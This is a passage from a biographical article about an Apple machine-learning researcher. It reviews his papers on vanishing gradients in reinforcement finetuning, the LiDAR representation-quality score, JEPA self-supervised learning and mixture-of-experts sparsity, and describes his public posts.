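*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) is about a different way training can stall. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, and Thilak was the fourth of its eight authors. The joint lead authors, Noam Razin and Hattie Zhou, did the work as interns at Apple.

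In reinforcement finetuning, a language model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For an input x, the gradient of the expected reward V is

∇V(x) = Σ p(y|x) · [r(x, y) − V(x)] · ∇log p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y, p is the output's probability and r is its reward. Each output counts according to how far its reward is from the average. If nearly everything the model is likely to write earns the same reward, the brackets are all close to zero and the gradient vanishes, even if that reward is terrible.

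Suppose the right answer gets a reward of 1, all others get −1, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that answer's score is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.5. Supervised finetuning, which shows the model the right answer and minimizes cross-entropy, has a slope of 0.999 in size when the probability is 0.001. It therefore learns fastest when the right answer is very unlikely, which is when reinforcement learning makes little progress.

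Razin and colleagues proved a general bound:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the model's scores are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs for x. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. A similar bound holds for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, and the affected inputs still contribute almost nothing to that gradient.

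The group looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many inputs had rewards that were low on average and hardly varied. One of these was NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, where the correlation between the initial variation in an input's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 for reinforcement finetuning and 0.05 for supervised finetuning. On IMDB film reviews, which had few such inputs, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

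The main alternative explanation for this correlation is that the model rarely produces good outputs, which makes the gradient hard to estimate. In the paper's most convincing experiment, the group ruled this out by building three classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement finetuning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the low-variation inputs, while supervised finetuning quickly succeeded.

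The remedy is to begin with some supervised finetuning. On NarrativeQA, the usual adjustments to reinforcement did not help:

| Method | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learning rate 100 times higher | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| More random outputs (temperature 1.5) | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Bonus for varied outputs (entropy weight 0.01) | 0.080 | 0.113 |
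| Supervised finetuning first | 0.537 | 0.544 |

The supervised phase can be short. After one with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. Some of this gain may come from the model learning the task from the labels. However, the short phase also greatly reduced the number of inputs with almost no variation in reward, as the group's explanation predicts. The group did not test large models or rewards learned from human feedback, so the 1% figure may not apply to training commercial chatbots.

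## Representation learning, model scaling and his present role, 2023–2026

Most of Thilak's papers since late 2023 are about self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled data with targets made from the data itself. The aim is to learn a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes an image or video, which other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Many of these networks use a joint-embedding design, in which they encode two versions of the same input and learn to make one representation predictable from the other.

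A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of the input and predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. I-JEPA, the version for images, has two encoders, a student and a teacher. The student encodes the visible patches of an image, and a small predictor network uses the result to predict the teacher's output for the hidden patches. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

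### LiDAR: judging a network without labels

The training loss of a joint-embedding network is a poor guide to how useful its representations are. Researchers usually test usefulness with a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a single linear layer on top of it with labelled examples, and measure the accuracy. This requires labels, and a network meant for many tasks needs many probes, which take time and computing power.

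In *LiDAR* (2023), Thilak, Huang and colleagues proposed a score that needs no labels. Thilak was the first of eight authors, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. The score builds on RankMe, a measure by Quentin Garrido and colleagues that estimates how many independent directions a network's outputs vary in. RankMe's weakness is that it also counts useless variation, and even a random network's outputs can vary in many directions.

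LiDAR, short for Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank, gives weight to variation that distinguishes one image from another. For I-JEPA, the program takes 1,000 images and makes 50 altered versions of each, with the same kind of masking as in training. It treats each image as a class of its own and computes two covariance matrices, which record how the outputs vary together. B describes how the average outputs for different images vary, and W describes how the versions of one image vary around their own average. The program combines them as

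M = W^(−1/2) · B · W^(−1/2)

With a single output, M is the variance between images divided by the variance within them. If these variances are 4 and 1, M is 4. If they are 4 and 40, M is 0.1, because the output changes more with the masking than with the image. With many outputs, the eigenvalues of M give this ratio for each independent direction.

The final step turns the eigenvalues into an effective rank. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their total, then

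LiDAR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equal eigenvalues have shares of 0.25 and give a score of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, since nearly all the useful variation lies in one direction. (The full definition adds tiny constants to W and to the shares to keep the calculation stable.)

To test LiDAR, the group trained many networks with different settings and ranked them both by LiDAR score and by probe accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The group used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. The group also tested its own improvement to the older measure, RankMe, which was to compute it on altered images.

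| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings from a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The exception is the test with random settings, where RankMe on altered images agreed best with the probes. This matters because Thilak and colleagues considered a grid search somewhat contrived, since the settings it holds fixed are already well tuned. LiDAR was still better for picking a single network from the random set. Networks selected with LiDAR reached 61.2% accuracy when it was computed from the student and 66.9% when it was computed from the teacher. Every version of RankMe led to 53.4%, and the best network available reached 69.0%. But the set had only 20 combinations of settings,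 so one good pick is weak evidence. LiDAR clearly improves on the original RankMe, but its advantage over the improved version depends on the test.

A high LiDAR score also does not guarantee quality. For VICReg networks with high-dimensional outputs, the group sometimes found that the score rose as accuracy fell. Scores are hard to compare across training methods because each method makes its altered versions differently.

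### Why JEPAs ignore noise

Thilak and his colleagues next studied why predicting representations should work better than predicting pixels. Masked autoencoders, the main alternative to JEPAs, reconstruct the hidden pixels, and researchers had noticed that JEPAs tend to learn more abstract features. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (NeurIPS 2024), Littwin, Saremi and colleagues looked for the cause in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Thilak was the fourth of seven authors.

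Their encoders are linear, with L layers, and their data consist of independent features. Two numbers describe each feature. The covariance λ measures how strongly the feature in the visible part varies together with the same feature in the hidden part. The regression coefficient ρ is λ divided by the feature's variance in the visible part, so it is low for a noisy feature even if λ is high. If w is the strength with which the encoder represents a feature, then during training

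JEPA: dw/dt = λ · w^(3 − 1/L) − λ · w³/ρ

Masked autoencoder: dw/dt = λ · w^(2 − 1/L) − λ · w³/ρ

The only difference is an exponent, but it has a large effect. Training stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at w = ρ^L for the JEPA and w = ρ^(L/(L+1)) for the autoencoder. With five layers, a clean feature with ρ = 0.9 and a noisy one with ρ = 0.5, the JEPA ends with strengths of 0.59 and 0.03, so it almost discards the noisy feature. The autoencoder ends with 0.92 and 0.56.

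The two networks also differ in which features they learn first. Both learn features with a high λ early, but a deep JEPA also tends to learn those with a high ρ early. When Littwin and colleagues built data in which λ rose across features while ρ fell, the two networks learned the features in opposite orders. This difference largely disappears in shallow encoders.

The proof requires special starting weights, although simulations with ordinary random weights behaved similarly. It also makes a bigger assumption, that the features are independent in a way that real images are not, and the group left practical networks for later work. A low-noise feature, such as a static background, is easy to predict but may be useless, and the group noted that its result might explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to slow or spurious features. The theory gives some support to LiDAR, which the paper describes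 as effectively counting the directions with a large regression coefficient.

### Telling the encoders where to look

I-JEPA is sensitive to which parts of a picture the designer hides. Part of a dog is easy to predict from other parts of the same dog, but a flower pot is hard to predict from the grass near it. If the hidden part is too hard to predict, the network may collapse, giving every input nearly the same representation.

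In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Enhancing JEPAs with Spatial Conditioning*, Littwin, Thilak and Gopalakrishnan (2024) tested a simple remedy. They gave the student's encoder the positions of the hidden patches and the teacher's encoder the positions of the visible ones, so that each could adapt its features to the difficulty of the prediction. Probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.8% to 76.7% for the smaller model and from 77.4% to 78.1% for the larger. Accuracy also depended much less on the size of the visible window.

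One of the measures was LiDAR, Thilak's own label-free score, which rose from 385 to 487 for the smaller model and from 437 to 547 for the larger. But the smaller model's accuracy at judging distance in synthetic scenes fell from 65.3% to 60.0%, so a rise in a single label-free score does not mean that a representation has improved for every task.

### Rethinking JEPA: training with a frozen teacher

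The most awkward part of a JEPA is its teacher network, which changes during training. If the student and teacher both gave the same constant output for every input, the loss would be zero but the network would have learned nothing. V-JEPA, the video version, avoids this by updating the teacher slowly and blocking gradients through it. Designers must tune that process carefully, and the teacher must have the same architecture as the student.

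Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, asked whether the teacher needs to move at all. Thilak and Littwin are the corresponding authors, and the first author, Xianhang Li, did the work as an intern. ML Anthology lists the paper under ICLR 2026. The group called its method SALT, for Static-teacher Asymmetric Latent Training. It has two stages:

1. Train a teacher to reconstruct the hidden pixels of videos.
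2. Freeze the teacher, then train a student and a predictor to match its representations of the hidden regions.

The student can no longer reach zero loss by collapsing to a constant output, because the frozen teacher's targets differ from video to video. The teacher can also be smaller than the student.

A small teacher saves a lot of computation because the teacher processes the whole video, while the student encodes only the visible patches, about a tenth of it. For the published V-JEPA 2 model with 1 billion parameters, the group's formula gives a total of 5.3 × 10²¹ floating point operations (FLOPs, the basic steps of arithmetic), of which running the teacher accounts for about 3.1 × 10²¹. SALT uses a teacher of 300 million parameters for every student in the table below, and its totals include the computation used to train that teacher.

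| Model | Parameters | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Motion accuracy | Appearance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, published | 300 million | 1.9 | 73.7% | 85.1% |
| V-JEPA 2, published | 600 million | 3.5 | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| V-JEPA 2, published | 1 billion | 5.3 | 75.3% | 86.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, retrained | 300 million | 1.4 | 68.2% | 83.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, retrained | 600 million | 2.6 | 73.4% | 84.6% |
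| SALT | 300 million | 1.2 | 74.9% | 85.4% |
| SALT | 600 million | 1.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| SALT | 1 billion | 1.9 | 76.2% | 86.8% |
| SALT | 2 billion | 2.6 | 76.1% | 87.2% |

The motion test is Something-Something-v2, where the classes depend on how things move, and the appearance test is Kinetics-400. For both tests, the group froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on top.

At 1 billion parameters, SALT used 64% less compute than the published V-JEPA 2. Part of that reduction came from SALT's smaller video frames, which were 224 pixels across instead of 256, and not from its teacher. The smaller frames alone cut the compute for the 600-million-parameter V-JEPA 2 from 3.5 to 2.6. The retrained models are a fairer comparison because they share SALT's frame size, its 3.6 million videos and its total number of training steps. SALT used about 42% less compute than the retrained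 model at 600 million parameters and 14% less at 300 million.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. On the motion test, SALT beat the retrained model by 6.7 points at the smaller size but by only 2.0 at the larger. It beat the published 300-million-parameter model by 1.2 points, even though that model had trained on more videos. Increasing SALT from 1 to 2 billion parameters did not improve its motion score, probably because of a shortage of data, according to Li and colleagues. On tests of intuitive physics, such as whether a hidden object continues to exist, retrained V-JEPA 2 models had slightly higher average scores than SALT at all three sizes tested.

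The most surprising result was that the teacher's quality mattered little. A student with about 2 billion parameters did best with the 300-million-parameter teacher, and larger teachers did not help. The best split of 240,000 training steps between teacher and student gave the teacher only 40,000. Students usually outperformed their teachers. Li and colleagues could not fully explain what makes a good teacher, and neither a teacher's loss nor its RankMe score predicted how well its student would do.

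Freezing the teacher also largely removes the problem LiDAR was meant to solve. For students of one fixed teacher, the training loss predicted later accuracy with an R² of 0.951 (where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). A developer can therefore follow a student's progress from the loss alone, though choosing the teacher still takes trial and error.

Thilak's most recent paper returns to images. In *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the predictor captions as well as visible patches. If a dog hides most of a room, the patches cannot show whether a bookshelf or a bare wall is behind it, but a caption can. The group argued that earlier remedies, including the spatial conditioning of 2024, left the prediction hard because they added no new information. In the new design, each patch can draw on the words most relevant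 to it, and the finished encoder needs no captions. The abstract reports better accuracy and more stable training than I-JEPA. However, the method is no longer purely self-supervised, because training depends on captions. For ImageNet, another AI model wrote about eight sentences per picture.

### How sparse a language model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, took Thilak back to language models, the subject of his 2023 paper on vanishing gradients. The paper, which appeared at ICML 2025, is about the mixture of experts (MoE), a network that uses only some of its parameters for each input. In place of one large block, a layer has many smaller ones called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has E experts and uses K for each token, its sparsity is

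S = (E − K) / E

With 20 experts and one in use, the sparsity is 95%. An ordinary dense network has a sparsity of zero.

In a sparse network, the number of parameters and the arithmetic per token can vary separately, whereas in a dense network they rise together. Training compute C is roughly 6 · Nₐ · D, where Nₐ is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 1 billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with 250 million can train on about 67 billion. A sparser model can therefore train on more text with the same compute, but it applies less computation to each token.

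The group trained models at sparsities of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98% by changing the total number of experts, the number in use or both. They also varied the total model size and used five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface that predicts the loss from size and sparsity, and found its lowest points.

The answer depends on whether total size has a limit. Without one, more sparsity lowered the loss at every budget. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. With the total size fixed, there was a best sparsity in between, and it changed in two ways:

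- It rose with the size of the model. Up to about 500 million parameters, a dense model was best at most budgets.
- It fell as the budget grew. A small budget leaves a large model short of training text, and sparsity stretches the budget over more tokens. With a bigger budget, extra computation per token becomes worth more.

According to a summary point in the paper's discussion, the best sparsity rises with the budget, but this looks like a slip because the main analysis and the appendix both show it falling.

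Abnar and colleagues also extended the standard formula for predicting loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, and e is the loss that remains however large they become. The third term adds the effect of sparsity, and the fourth lets that effect depend on model size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adopts this form with a different definition of sparsity. It reports the same pattern in new training runs, which makes the finding more credible. As sparsity rises, total parameters increase, active parameters decrease and the loss falls.

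Lower training loss did not always improve performance on later tasks. In most categories, models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their sparsity, but denser models did better at reading comprehension. The group suspected that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks. The bigger limitation is that FLOPs don't measure memory use or traffic between chips, both of which can grow with sparsity. The result that near-total sparsity is best therefore applies to an idealized budget, and companies may have to use much less sparsity on real hardware.

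Thilak probably joined the project after Samira Abnar had begun it, then took a substantial part in it. In a January 2025 post, he recalled Abnar telling him when he joined in 2024 that the mixture of experts was "an interesting architecture or so", and he credited the "brilliant work" to her and Harshay Shah. The paper lists all three as core contributors. Thilak's name comes last of six, a position that often indicates a supervisor, but his account suggests he did not have that role.

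### Present role and public statements

Thilak's Bluesky profile describes him as "ML Engineer-ist @ Apple Machine Learning Research", apparently a blend of "engineer" and "scientist". The latest evidence of his position is the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, which lists him at Apple.

The profile shows nine posts and reposts from January to May 2025, nearly all about other people's work. Their subjects include Apple papers on steering language models, on combining diffusion models (which generate images) and on scaling laws for models that handle text and pictures. He reposted the release of code and a demo iPhone app for FastVLM, an Apple model that interprets images on the device. In February he advertised an internship for a PhD student interested in reinforcement learning for language models, with Littwin as the contact. In April he recommended Reptrix, a software library for measuring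 the quality of representations. Its makers had also developed α-ReQ, one of the earlier measures that the LiDAR paper criticizes.

None of the nine posts mentions AI alignment, safety or risk. The posts cover only about three months, so he may have discussed these subjects elsewhere.
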